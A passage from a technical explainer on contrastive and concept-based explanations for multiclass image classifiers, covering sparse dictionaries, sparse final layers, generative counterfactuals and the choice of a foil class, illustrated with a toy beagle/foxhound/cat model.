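| Foxhound | Dog shape | 3 | 3 | 0 | Shared |
| Foxhound | Small size | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Opposed |
| Cat | Dog shape | 3 | 0 | 3 | One-sided |
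| Cat | Cat-like face | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | One-sided |

In the ResNet-50, several important elements strongly raised both the beagle and foxhound logits, which cancelled much of their effect on the choice between the two breeds. For beagles and Rhodesian ridgebacks, more elements raised the beagle logit while hardly changing the ridgeback logit or slightly lowering it. The network therefore had more evidence to separate this pair, which may explain why it confuses them less often.

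Visser and colleagues tested the scores by deleting elements in two ways. One sets the chosen coefficients to zero and rebuilds the activations from the other elements. The other subtracts the component along the chosen directions from the original activations. When the remaining layers are linear, the first method tests little beyond the arithmetic, because deleting an element changes the rebuilt margin by exactly its score. The second is more informative, although it also removes part of any other element that points in a similar direction.

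They applied the second method to 202 class pairs and deleted two elements at a time. Deleting the elements with the highest contrastive scores moved the margin in the predicted direction more than deleting random elements or those with the highest ordinary importance. The advantage over ordinary importance was larger when the aim was to find evidence for the foil. This makes sense because ordinary importance measures evidence for the target, which often also favours the target over a particular foil, but it does not measure evidence for the foil.

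A further experiment used the ImageNet class hierarchy, in which beagle belongs to dog, dog to carnivore, and so on. For 12 target classes, the researchers chose foils at increasing distances in the hierarchy and changed the two elements with the highest contrastive scores. They compared the effect on the pair's margin with the effect on the margin between a broad group and all other classes:

specificity = pair effect / (pair effect + group effect)

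A specificity near 1 means that the elements mainly affect the choice between the two classes, and a value near 0 means that they mainly affect the broad category. For beagle against foxhound, specificity was low when the group was "dog" or "carnivore". It tended to rise with more distant foils and broader groups, and the rank correlations were consistently positive across the tested classes.

The toy classifier would show the opposite trend across foils. With foxhound as the foil, removing small size changes the beagle-foxhound margin by 1 and the margin of both dogs over cat by 0.12, which gives a specificity of 0.89. With cat as the foil, the top element is dog shape, and removing it changes both margins by 3, so specificity falls to 0.5. The low value for beagle and foxhound in the ResNet-50 therefore suggests that its beagle elements mix evidence for the breed with evidence for dogs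 in general, as Visser and colleagues also conclude.

The rise with distance is weaker evidence for the method. Similar classes tend to have similar weight vectors, so almost any change to the activations moves the margin between them less than the margin between distant classes. Random elements might produce the same trend. Repeating the experiment with them would show how much of the trend depends on the contrastive scores.

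The method has two further limits. Ten elements cannot reproduce the activations exactly, so Visser and colleagues trust the order and signs of the scores more than their sizes. Each class also has its own dictionary. Element 2 for beagle has no counterpart among the ten foxhound elements, and the beagle dictionary may lack a property found only in foxhounds. Explaining "foxhound rather than beagle" with the foxhound dictionary may therefore not give the reverse of the explanation for "beagle rather than foxhound", even though the two margins are exact negatives.

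### One dictionary for all classes

A shared dictionary would remove this asymmetry. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues trained one TopK sparse autoencoder per layer for three vision transformers and tested them on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They measured an element's importance by its estimated effect on the difference between the target logit and the mean logit of all classes. This class-mean convention gives close rivals no extra weight.

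They then kept only the most important elements in each layer and set the others to their median activations. Their faithfulness score measures how much of the target's advantage over the mean logit remains, averaged over different numbers of elements. In a transformer trained with labels, the score on 1,500 images was 94% for dictionary elements and 61% for neurons. In two transformers pretrained by other methods, the corresponding scores were 85% and 43% in one, and 82% and 32% in the other. A few dictionary elements preserved this advantage better than the same number of neurons, but the experiment did not test whether they preserved the margins between similar classes.

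In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) build the class labels into the autoencoder's dictionary. They train it on CLIP representations of images from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and one configuration has 16,384 dictionary elements. Alongside the autoencoder, they learn a table that assigns each element to classes, perhaps one class for a specialised element and a dozen for a general one. The total number of assignments is fixed, so assigning one element to many classes leaves fewer for the rest.

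A class's score is the share of an image's active elements that the table assigns to that class. In the toy example, suppose dog shape belongs to both dog classes, small size to beagle, and the cat-like face to cat. With all three active, beagle scores 2/3 and the other two classes score 1/3 each. Training raises the correct class's score by changing the table and the encoder together. The score depends on which elements are active, not how strongly, so one large coefficient can't dominate it.

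Stępień and colleagues report that the table closely matches one computed afterwards from held-out images. This confirms that the elements are class-correlated, but it does not show how a particular classifier uses them, because the table comes from the image labels rather than a classifier's logits.

### Final layers with a few features per class

Another approach changes the network so that each class depends on only a few features. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) keeps the encoder and replaces the final layer with one that has mostly zero weights. The new layer minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty:

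λ·[(1 − α)·½·Σ w² + α·Σ |w|]

The second term pushes small weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer nonzero weights. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) applies the same penalty, with α = 0.99, to the layer that connects predicted concepts to classes, and adjusts λ until the layer reaches a chosen sparsity.

The measured costs in accuracy are moderate:

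| Source | Features per class | Features in total | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers* (ImageNet) | About 20 | Up to 2,048 | Small; the chosen layer is within 5% of the best |
| *Take 5* (2023) | At most 5 | Up to 2,048 | 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points |
| *Take 5* | At most 5 | 50 | 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points |

Most of the accuracy lost in *Take 5* comes from making classes share a small pool of features. Without a limit on the pool, each class can have its own detectors, and "beagle because the beagle detector fired" explains very little. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of an earlier model, PIP-Net, and therefore use fewer features than classes. They tested their method on 200 bird species, car models and ImageNet.

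For bird classification, the method selects 50 of ResNet-50's 2,048 features and assigns exactly five to each species. An optimiser chooses features that correlate strongly with their assigned species and differ from each other. No two species may have the same five, but 50 features allow more than 2 million different sets. On average, each feature is assigned to 20 species. The encoder then continues training with the assignments fixed.

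Each weight is 1 if the feature is assigned to the class and 0 otherwise, and there are no biases. Features that two classes share therefore visibly cancel, and the margin between the classes is the sum of the features that only the target has minus the sum of those that only the foil has. In the paper's example, Rottweiler and Doberman differ only in the feature for the head. This design also prevents arbitrary common shifts. If each selected feature is assigned to some classes but not all, adding the same nonzero vector to every class's weights would make some weights something other than 0 or 1.

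This simplicity has drawbacks. A feature cannot count as evidence against a class, so the toy foxhound, which has a weight of −1 on small size, would need a separate feature for large size. Norrenbrock and colleagues report better accuracy than other compact interpretable models, but their model is still less accurate than ordinary networks. The explanation also describes the retrained network rather than the original, whose features may differ.

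### Features of the network or products of the method

Researchers who leave the network unchanged face a different problem, because several dictionaries can fit the same latent vectors. Suppose every beagle photograph has h = (1, 1, 0), every foxhound (1, 0, 0) and every cat (0, 0, 1). One dictionary that reproduces these vectors exactly contains dog shape (1, 0, 0), small size (0, 1, 0) and a cat-like face (0, 0, 1). Another replaces small size with a beagle element, (1, 1, 0), and it also reproduces them exactly.

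The second dictionary is sparser because it represents a beagle with one active element instead of two. The direction (1, 0, 0) still looks like dog shape, but it fires only on foxhounds. This resembles feature absorption, in which a specific element replaces a general one on some inputs. A sparsity penalty can therefore turn a concept that classes share into separate class detectors. The two dictionaries can have different results on all three criteria for class-correlated elements, even though the beagle-foxhound margin is 2 in both.

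Mathematicians have studied when such a decomposition is unique. According to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), most sparse autoencoders assume that activations are a fixed linear function of the underlying concepts, as in classical dictionary learning. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that unique recovery also requires conditions on the dictionary, such as little overlap between elements. Whether trained autoencoders meet these conditions is poorly understood. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that encoders that compute the coefficients in one step are guaranteed to find the correct ones only when the largest overlap between any two elements is small. Related classes such as dog breeds could easily need overlapping elements.

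Stępień and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders trained from different random starts learned substantially different dictionaries. They suggest that this happens partly because the training lacks outside guidance, which class labels could provide, but they do not test this explanation. Labels would also make the dictionary depend more on the categories researchers chose.

Flovik's results partly address this problem. Across ten autoencoders trained from different starting points, suppressing the dominant "church" element had nearly the same effect on accuracy, even though the elements themselves could vary. The network's reliance on this evidence therefore depends fairly little on which dictionary is used. However, the test covered a dominant element in a ten-class problem, where one direction accounts for most of a class. The finer elements that separate similar breeds may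 be less stable. The high faithfulness scores of Kim and colleagues support using dictionaries to summarize a network's computation, but several different dictionaries could score equally well.

A dictionary can also leave out information about the class. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained two-class classifiers to separate harmful from harmless biology questions. A classifier given only the unreconstructed part, h − ĥ, performed about as well as one given the dictionary elements. The researchers describe the work as preliminary and suggest that the sparsity penalty may make coefficients too small, leaving a remnant of each element in the unreconstructed part. If so, an experimenter who sets a coefficient to zero but adds the unreconstructed part back would remove only some of the concept and underestimate how much the network depends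 on it.

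## Generating examples that change the predicted class

Researchers usually name a dictionary element or latent direction by looking at the images that activate it most. They can also use a generative model to alter one property of a photograph, such as the size of a dog, and record how the classifier's output changes. A heatmap might show that the dog's head matters, but a generated image can also show what kind of head would change the predicted class.

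### Two latent spaces

A generative model, or generator, turns a list of numbers (its latent code) into an image. An encoder trained with it does the reverse. Together they allow an experiment called latent traversal:

1. The encoder converts a photograph into a latent code.
2. The experimenter raises or lowers one number in the code, a latent factor, and keeps the others fixed.
3. The generator turns the altered code into a new image.
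4. The classifier processes this image, and the experimenter records all K probabilities.

If the output changes, the new image is a counterfactual: a version of the input that would have received a different answer.

The generator's latent space is separate from the classifier's. The code must contain everything needed to draw the image, including the lawn behind the dog, whereas h only needs to support the classification. One generator factor can therefore change several entries of h or none at all. Suppose a generator alters the toy photograph in three ways:

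| Image | Classifier's h | Beagle | Foxhound | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.703 | 0.259 | 0.039 |
| Larger body | (1, −0.5, 0.2) | 0.259 | 0.703 | 0.039 |
| More cat-like head | (0.2, 0.5, 1) | 0.124 | 0.046 | 0.830 |
| Lawn replaced by sofa | (1, 0.5, 0.2) | 0.703 | 0.259 | 0.039 |

The larger body and the cat-like head both make beagle much less probable, so their effects look similar from that probability alone. The other columns show that the larger body switches the more probable breed from beagle to foxhound, while the cat-like head leaves beagle 2.7 times as probable as foxhound but makes cat more probable than either.

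A traversal changes the image rather than h, so it can show that the output responds to body size, but it can't show which of the classifier's latent features is responsible.

### Factors that carry information about the predicted class

Many of a generator's factors may have no effect on the classifier. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, therefore train the generator to concentrate the classifier's response in a few factors, u. The remaining factors, v, help to draw realistic images but need not affect the predicted class Y. Training maximises:

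I(u; Y) + λ·D

D measures how well the generated images match the data, and λ sets its weight. I(u; Y) is the mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the predicted class from knowing u:

I(u; Y) = average over u of Σ_k p(k|u)·log(p(k|u) / p(k))

Here p(k|u) is the average probability of class k over images generated with the same u and different v, and p(k) is the average over all generated images.

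Mutual information usually measures only correlation, but here it measures a causal effect because the model draws u and v independently, so the output depends on u in the same way whether u is set or only observed. Without D, a factor could affect the classifier through impossible inputs. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give the example of telling a loan applicant that a *negative* number of late payments would have secured the loan.

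The objective has been analysed mathematically for two classes, a linear generator, and normally distributed data with equal variance in every direction. If the classifier's output depends only on w·x, the best single factor in u moves the image x along w, and all the factors in v move it at right angles to w. This holds for any positive λ. The two classes remain equally common overall, so the information is highest when u alone determines which side of the boundary an image is on.

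The equal widths matter because, if the input features were correlated, a generator that matched the data exactly would do best with a factor along the activation pattern Σ_x·w instead of along the weight vector w.

A second example shows what λ does. The classifier outputs "yes" only if an image lies on the correct side of two perpendicular boundaries, and both of the generator's factors belong to u. With a small λ, the two factors point in nearly the same direction, the diagonal along which the output changes most. A larger λ pushes them apart because two nearly parallel factors can't reproduce the spread of the data.

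### What mutual information leaves out when there are many classes

Mutual information works for any number of classes, since it sums over them. It also depends only on probabilities, so adding a constant to every logit doesn't change it. But it is a single number, so it doesn't identify which classes a factor separates.

Suppose a factor has two equally common settings. One gives beagle, foxhound and cat the probabilities (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the other gives them (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The factor separates beagle from foxhound, and its mutual information with the class is 0.105 nats. If the second setting gave (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) instead, the factor would separate beagle from cat, but the mutual information would be the same. The experimenter therefore has to look at the probabilities to see which classes the factor separates.

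When u has several factors, the objective also does not determine which contrast each factor represents. It uses their joint information, and the model draws them from a Gaussian that is the same in every direction, so rotating the factors among themselves and adjusting the generator to match changes neither the information nor the images. A factor that separates beagle from foxhound before the rotation might mix that contrast with dog against cat afterwards. The details of training may still favour one set of axes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also describe a variant that does depend on the axes, because it averages the information from each factor separately.

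Their image experiments used a variational autoencoder, an encoder and generator trained together so that the codes follow a bell curve:

| Classes | Factors in u | Factors in v | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3 and 8 | 1 | 7 | 99.6% |
| Handwritten 1, 4 and 9 | 2 | 2 | 99.6% |
| T-shirt, dress and coat | 2 | 4 | 95.2% |

For the digits 3 and 8, changing the factors in u turned one digit into the other, while changing those in v altered the slant and thickness of the strokes but not the predicted class. With three digits, raising one factor in u closed the top of a 4 until it became a 9. This description of the change from 4 to 9 came from inspecting the images and the classifier's predictions as the factor increased.

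For the clothes, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also replaced one factor at a time with a random value in each validation image. Accuracy fell substantially when they replaced a factor in u but hardly changed when they replaced one in v. The factors in u carried 1.03 nats of information about the class, close to the maximum of log 3 (about 1.10). From this, they calculate that u alone would predict the classifier's answer with an error below 5%.

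### Moving along named attributes

When a classifier has K classes, an image's predicted class can change to any of the K − 1 others, rather than to the single alternative in the two-class case, so a method that searches for counterfactuals needs a rule for choosing among them.

*Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) starts with named attributes, such as baldness or heavy makeup. The method uses StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces, without retraining it. A second network, the shift predictor, receives a latent code and a list of desired attributes and returns a new code. Its loss has two parts: the cross-entropy between the desired attributes and those an attribute classifier predicts for the image generated from the new code, and the distance between the old and new codes. Training therefore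 requires no manual labels for the generated faces.

The method then computes two scores for each attribute. *Necessity* is the probability that, for an image with the attribute and a positive answer, changing the attribute makes the answer negative. *Sufficiency* is the probability that introducing the attribute turns a negative answer positive. Alipour and colleagues used 200 generated faces to test a two-class network that labels faces as attractive or not. Increasing makeup or youth was most likely to turn a negative answer positive, and increasing baldness or a moustache was most likely to do the reverse.

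For K classes, each attribute would need a necessity score for every ordered pair of target and foil. In the toy classifier, for example, removing dog shape is enough to change the answer to "cat" but can never change "beagle" to "foxhound".

Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, tested classifiers with more classes. They look for a pertinent negative, a small set of properties whose *absence* keeps the prediction as it is. For each image, an optimiser searches a generator's latent space for a new image that balances several aims:

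- no attribute that the original had becomes weaker;
- as few attributes as possible are present;
- the image and its latent code stay close to the original;
- some other class scores higher than the original one.

The last aim uses the difference between the highest competing score and the original class's score, so a shift shared by all the logits cancels. The prediction can change to any other class. For the toy beagle, it would probably change to foxhound, the closest competitor. Searching specifically for "cat" would require setting it as the target class.

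One of Luss and colleagues' classifiers has eight classes, which combine young or old, male or female, and smiling or not. For a photograph labelled "young, smiling man", the search added brown hair, makeup and a fringe, which changed the label to "old, smiling woman". When they changed the search settings to favour fewer additions, one added attribute was enough to change the same photograph's label to "young man, not smiling". The settings affected both the explanation and the new class.

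Another classifier sorts images of skin lesions into seven types. The images have no labelled attributes, so Luss and colleagues used ten factors from a variational autoencoder that appeared to control size, roundness, darkness and the border. Making one melanoma rounder changed its predicted class to nevus, or mole, which fits the medical observation that melanomas tend to be asymmetrical.

Luss and colleagues report that pertinent negatives change the class 100% of the time. The search accepts only images that change the class, so this rate doesn't show that the attributes are the right ones. Participants in a 200-person user study preferred pertinent negatives to other forms of explanation, which is stronger evidence that they are useful to readers than that they describe the classifier accurately.

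### Discovering directions without names

Named attributes limit the search to properties that someone thought of in advance. StylEx, introduced in *Explaining in Style* (2021), looks for unnamed attributes. It trains a StyleGAN2 together with an encoder and adds a loss that compares the classifier's output on each reconstructed image with its output on the original. The generator also takes the classifier's output as input.

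StylEx then searches the generator's style coordinates, the numbers that control its layers. For a chosen destination class, it takes images that the classifier assigns to other classes and raises and lowers each coordinate. It keeps the coordinate that increases the destination class's logit most on average, sets aside the images strongly affected by that change, and repeats the search on the rest. To explain a single image, it can also combine coordinates until the predicted class changes. For one leaf classified as sick, this took three changes, each with a small effect.

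With several classes, this ranking has the usual weakness of a single logit. Suppose the destination is foxhound and the toy photograph is the starting point:

| Change in h | Foxhound logit | Foxhound probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.259 |
| Dog shape up by 1 | 5.5 | 0.268 |
| Small size down by 1 | 3.5 | 0.703 |

Ranking features by their effect on the foxhound logit puts dog shape first, but only the change in small size makes the classifier predict foxhound. Ranking them by their effect on the foxhound logit's margin over the beagle logit would correctly put small size first.

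*Explaining in Style* applies StylEx to seven classifiers. Five have two classes, such as cats and dogs, and the other two identify species of wild cats and birds. A user study covered four of the two-class problems. Participants watched two animations of different attributes on one image and chose the one that matched a pair of animations of a single attribute. They were correct 92% to 98% of the time with StylEx, and 65% to 91% with attributes from an earlier method that used an ordinary StyleGAN2. *Explaining in Style* reports that the earlier method's attributes had little effect on the leaf classifier, yet participants matched them correctly 91% of the time. People can therefore easily recognise an attribute that hardly affects the classifier.

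*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) replaces StyleGAN2 with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. An encoder summarises each image in a code, which is combined with the classifier's output. As in StylEx, a loss penalises reconstructions that change the classifier's output.

DiffEx finds its directions by contrastive learning. It trains small networks that each shift the codes of many images, so that one network's shifts resemble each other across images but differ from those of the other networks. It ranks the directions only after this training, by how much each raises the average probability of the destination class. In the toy example above, this criterion would correctly rank small size first. But Bourou and colleagues tested it only on two-class problems, where the difference matters less.

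One test used a classifier that labels faces as male or female. Not all of the ten directions changed its output. The most important one shortened the hair, and another added makeup. The other two tests used microscope images of treated and untreated cells. For one drug, the directions removed cytoplasm, reduced the number of nuclei or clustered them. For a drug that scatters the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside the cell, every direction produced the same scattering.

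Bourou and colleagues compared DiffEx with Global Counterfactual Directions (GCD), which also uses a diffusion model but does not train it with the classifier. Similarity to the original image runs up to 1, and a lower distance from real images is better:

| Test | Method | Distance from real images | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | GCD | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Faces | DiffEx | 0.12 | 0.67 |
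| Cells, first drug | DiffEx | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Cells, Golgi | DiffEx | 0.032 | 0.69 |

GCD found no explanation for either set of cells. On faces, it changed the classifier's output more than DiffEx did, but it also altered several attributes at once. Both measures assess image quality, and neither tests whether the visible change caused the new prediction.

### Features that the generator adds or hides

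A person compares two images and attributes the change in predicted class to the difference they can see. This inference can be wrong because the classifier's input also includes pixel differences that people overlook.

The generator may fail to draw a feature that the classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* warns that a generator trained on retinal photographs will not necessarily show the signs of a particular disease. If it leaves them out, no traversal can reveal that the classifier relies on them. High mutual information does not rule this out, because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues calculate it from generated images. Their figure of less than 5% error could hold for those images even if the classifier used another feature in real photographs.

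An edit may also add a feature besides the intended one. If foxhounds in the training photographs usually stand on grass, making a dog larger might also put grass behind it. The classifier could then be responding to the grass while the person attributes the change to the dog's size. Alipour and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate attributes well. Luss and colleagues' method is supposed only to add attributes, but in one example it removed a woman's fringe while changing her predicted label to "male". The method discourages removal with a penalty, which other terms in the objective can outweigh.

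The classifier loss in StylEx and DiffEx addresses hidden features by penalising the generator for leaving out details the classifier needs, but it may also encourage the generator to add details. The loss is low whenever the classifier gives the intended output, whether the generator draws a visible sign of disease or a faint pattern with the same effect. Such patterns occur in adversarial examples, which are images with slight changes that alter the classification but mean nothing to people.

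The simplest check is to run the classifier on reconstructed images before changing any factor. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues include the classifier's accuracy on these images as a baseline for their clothes classifier. With DiffEx, accuracy on generated images was 99.5% for faces, and 100% and 95% for the two sets of cells. High accuracy doesn't rule out adversarial artefacts, although Bourou and colleagues take it as a sign that the images contain none. An artefact that pushes the classifier towards the right answer would also raise accuracy, and the training loss rewards agreement in the classifier's output. The generator also receives that output as an input. With many classes, accuracy can also miss changes in the probabilities of the other classes when the top class stays the same. Comparing all K probabilities for each image would detect these changes.

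O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also vary the factors in v and confirm that the output stays nearly constant, which makes it less likely that just any change to the image would alter the output. Image quality needs a separate check. When their generator was too small, the factors in u still changed the output and the one in v did not, but the images only weakly resembled the training data.

Alipour and colleagues tested their necessity and sufficiency scores on a logistic regression whose weights they knew. As expected, attributes with negative weights, such as baldness, had high necessity scores when increased. The regression receives only attribute scores, not pixels, so a faint pattern in an image could affect it only by changing those attribute scores. The check supports how they calculate necessity and sufficiency, but it is a weak test for hidden changes in an image.

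Bourou and colleagues compare their generated images with measurements of real cells, which confirm that the treatment spreads the Golgi apparatus over a larger area. This difference is therefore a class-correlated property of real cells, not an artifact of the generator, but the classifier might still respond to something else that changes with it. One way to test this would be to edit only the Golgi apparatus in a real photograph and run the classifier again.

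## Choosing the comparison when there are many classes

If a classifier with 1,000 classes no longer labels a photograph a beagle after an edit, it can assign any of the other 999 classes. Explaining why it originally predicted beagle rather than another class requires choosing that other class, called the foil, from the same 999.

### Four possible comparisons

The easiest foil to find is the runner-up, the class with the second-highest probability. A user can also name a foil, such as the class they expected to see. A third option mixes all the competing classes in proportion to their probabilities (the weighted contrast), and a fourth compares whole groups, such as all dogs against all cats. For the toy photograph, gradient × input gives:

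| Question | Dog shape | Small size | Cat-like face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why beagle rather than foxhound, the runner-up? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Why beagle rather than cat, the user's foil? | 3 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Why beagle rather than the weighted mixture? | 0.39 | 0.93 | −0.08 |
| Why a dog rather than a cat? | 3 | 0.23 | −0.60 |

Small size matters most in the first and third rows, and dog shape matters most in the other two. The mixture resembles the runner-up here because foxhound has 87% of the probability not assigned to beagle.

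A small change in the input can change which class is the runner-up. Suppose beagle, foxhound and cat had probabilities of 0.50, 0.26 and 0.24. A slight change in the lighting could make cat the runner-up instead of foxhound, and the most important feature might then switch from small size to dog shape. The weighted mixture would hardly change, but a comparison with it doesn't answer a question that a person would naturally ask.

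An improbable class can still be a useful foil. A doctor may want to know why a network did not answer "cancer" even if its two most probable answers were harmless conditions. Software that always uses the runner-up as the foil would compare the two harmless conditions instead.

### Why people ask for a contrast

A complete answer to "why beagle?" would have to cover every feature that affects any of the logits. The answer to "why beagle rather than foxhound?" is much shorter because it can leave out whatever the two classes share. The philosopher Peter Lipton made a similar point about explanations in general. According to *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), he held that contrastive explanations are often easier to produce than exhaustive ones, and closer to how people reason.

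The foil also determines which answers are relevant. If a friend asks why you took the train, "the motorway was closed" is a good answer if they mean "rather than drive", but not if they mean "rather than stay at home". In conversation, the context usually makes the foil clear. An explanation program lacks that context unless the user provides it, so using the runner-up as the foil is a guess about what the user expected.

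Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, draw on cognitive research to argue that explanations must be contrastive to mean anything tangible to people. They distinguish the causes of a model's decision from the intentions people read into an explanation. An explanation can describe the causes correctly and still mislead. For example, if a heatmap shows the evidence for beagle over foxhound but is labelled only "beagle", a reader may take it for all the evidence that the animal is a beagle. The label should therefore also name the foil, which here is foxhound.

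This research is about what people want from an explanation. It does not show that one contrast is enough to describe a softmax decision, which depends on all K logits.

### What a single foil can hide

A person who saw only the foxhound comparison for the toy photograph would miss dog shape, the feature that rules out cats.

The problem is worse for a class that the model chooses by ruling out all the others. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this possibility in text classifiers that select some words and then predict from them, and a softmax classifier can do the same. Suppose the toy classifier had a fourth class, "other animal", whose logit is always 0. In a photograph of a horse, hooves lower the beagle and foxhound logits to −3, and a long face lowers the cat logit to −3. "Other animal" then wins with probability 0.87, although no feature raises its logit.

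A comparison with beagle would include only the hooves, and a comparison with cat only the long face. The log-odds against all the other classes combined depend on both features, falling by 2.6 without the hooves and by 2.0 without the long face. One practical remedy is to give two explanations, one against the foil that interests the user and one against all the other classes combined.

### Grouping similar classes

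A hierarchy of classes can reduce the number of comparisons. Suppose 1,000 classes form ten groups, each with ten subgroups of ten classes. An explanation can then cover, in three steps, why the classifier chose the group, the subgroup and the class. Each step has nine alternatives, which makes 27 comparisons instead of 999. For the classifier as a whole, the number of pairs drops from 499,500 to 4,995. The log-probability of the prediction splits into one part per step, just as the beagle's split into two.

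ImageNet comes with a hierarchy of classes, which Visser and colleagues used to test how specific their contrastive concepts were. But a hierarchy made by people may not match the similarities that a network has learned. A confusion matrix can help find those learned similarities, because it counts how often the network mistakes each class for another. If similar classes are next to each other in the matrix, most of the errors form blocks along the diagonal.

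In *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers*, Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues (2020) point out that this method works poorly with many classes. A large matrix usually has more cells than there are labelled images, so most cells are empty. Common classes dominate the ordering. The matrix also records only the top prediction for each image, so a classifier that made no mistakes would appear to have no similar classes.

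One method calculates the correlation between the scores of two classes over many images. Two classes are similar if their scores tend to rise and fall together, even when the network never confuses them. The method needs no labels. It worked better with logits than with probabilities, because most probabilities are close to zero, which leaves only small clusters visible.

For a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, the correlations formed two large blocks, indoor and outdoor, matching the dataset's own hierarchy. For a network that recognises 527 kinds of sound, they also formed large "inside" and "outside" groups, but the official hierarchy puts both under a minor heading. An explanation based on that hierarchy would have given the distinction little prominence.

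A drawback of raw logits is that all the classes look more similar if the logits share a shift whose size varies between images. Subtracting each image's mean logit first would prevent this. Alsallakh and colleagues also tried ranks based on probabilities, which these shifts do not affect.

Some similarities do not fit into a hierarchy. Alsallakh and colleagues examined a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities, which gives about 3.4 million pairs of classes. Their clustering algorithm built a hierarchy that divided the celebrities first by gender and then by features such as skin and hair colour. Celebrities who usually wear glasses were similar to each other, but they were scattered across the hierarchy because each class can have only one place in it. A different algorithm, which allows a class to belong to several groups, grouped the glasses wearers together.

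When the researchers collected new photographs of these people without glasses, the people's scores dropped and the network often misidentified them. This is stronger evidence that the network used glasses than the correlations alone, although the new photographs may also have differed from the old ones in other ways.

### Predictions without a clear winner

If small size falls from 0.5 to 0.02 in the toy photograph, the probabilities become 0.49 for beagle, 0.47 for foxhound and 0.04 for cat. The margin between the breeds is 0.04, and all of it comes from small size. This correctly explains why beagle is slightly ahead, but a user would probably rather know why the classifier gives the two breeds nearly equal probabilities.

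A near tie can arise because the features that separate the classes are almost absent, as they are here, or because they are strong and contradict each other. If small size contributed 2 to the beagle's margin and long legs contributed −2, the margin would also be close to zero. In the first case, a clearer photograph might help. In the second, the photograph already contains plenty of evidence, and the animal may be a crossbreed. Because the margin is close to zero in both cases, the individual contributions are needed to tell them apart.

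Another option is to explain the uncertainty itself, using the entropy of the probabilities as the explanation target:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

The entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all the classes are equally probable. Its slope with respect to each logit is:

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(log p_k + H)

In the near tie, gradient × input assigns −0.30 to dog shape, 0.06 to the cat-like face and almost 0 to small size. Dog shape reduces the uncertainty by making cat unlikely, and the cat-like face increases it slightly. The remaining doubt between the breeds comes from the absence of a clear sign of size, but an attribution to the features that are present assigns almost nothing to an absent one.

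Some systems return a prediction set, a list of plausible classes, instead of a single answer. A simple rule adds classes in order of probability until their total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, the original toy photograph gives the set {beagle, foxhound}, which totals 96.1%. The margin of both dogs over the cat explains why the set excludes cat, and dog shape contributes most to that margin. The margin between the dogs shows that small size could settle the choice within the set. A threshold of 97% would add cat without any change in the network, so an explanation of a prediction set should state the rule.

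#### Sets of concepts that keep or change the answer

A prediction can also have several equally valid explanations. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, define two kinds:

- An **abductive explanation** is a minimal set of concepts that is enough to keep the prediction, whichever of the other concepts the experimenter erases.
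- A **contrastive explanation** is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction.

"Contrastive" has a different meaning here, because the prediction may change to any class. In the toy photograph, erasing dog shape changes the prediction to cat, while erasing small size produces a tie between the two breeds. If a tie counts as a change, both features are contrastive explanations, but the definition does not record which class each feature keeps the classifier from predicting. Recording the new class after each erasure would link each explanation to a specific foil.

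Checking an abductive explanation exactly would require trying every combination of the other concepts, and the experiments used vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the original prediction into a different one. Under this assumption, it is enough to erase all the other concepts at once and run the last part of the network a single time. They report experiments that support the assumption, but the toy classifier violates it:

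| Concepts kept | Beagle logit | Foxhound logit | Cat logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small size | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Beagle |
| Small size, cat-like face | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 | Cat |
| Dog shape, small size | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | Beagle |
| All three | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.6 | Beagle |

The quick check would accept small size alone as a sufficient explanation. But restoring the cat-like face changes the answer to cat, so the correct abductive explanation is dog shape and small size together. The assumption can fail whenever a concept supports a competing class, and there are more chances for this when there are many classes.

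Canizales and colleagues tested three kinds of network on two datasets with ten classes each. For satellite images of lakes that one network mistook for pasture, one combination of their methods found an average of more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image. To make such results readable, they looked for explanations that apply to many images with the same outcome, such as all correctly classified cars. In each of their four main cases, five or fewer explanations covered every image for at least one way of erasing concepts.

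Some of the common explanations look wrong. For example, one of the explanations most often valid for ships consisted of boat, sausage, wreck and sea. The concept "sausage" could come from a flaw in the network or from the method, which takes its concept directions from CLIP's text encoder.

When the top classes are nearly tied, erasing almost any concept that favours the winning class could change the prediction. Short contrastive explanations are then easy to find, but each is less informative about the decision.

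### Choosing between words

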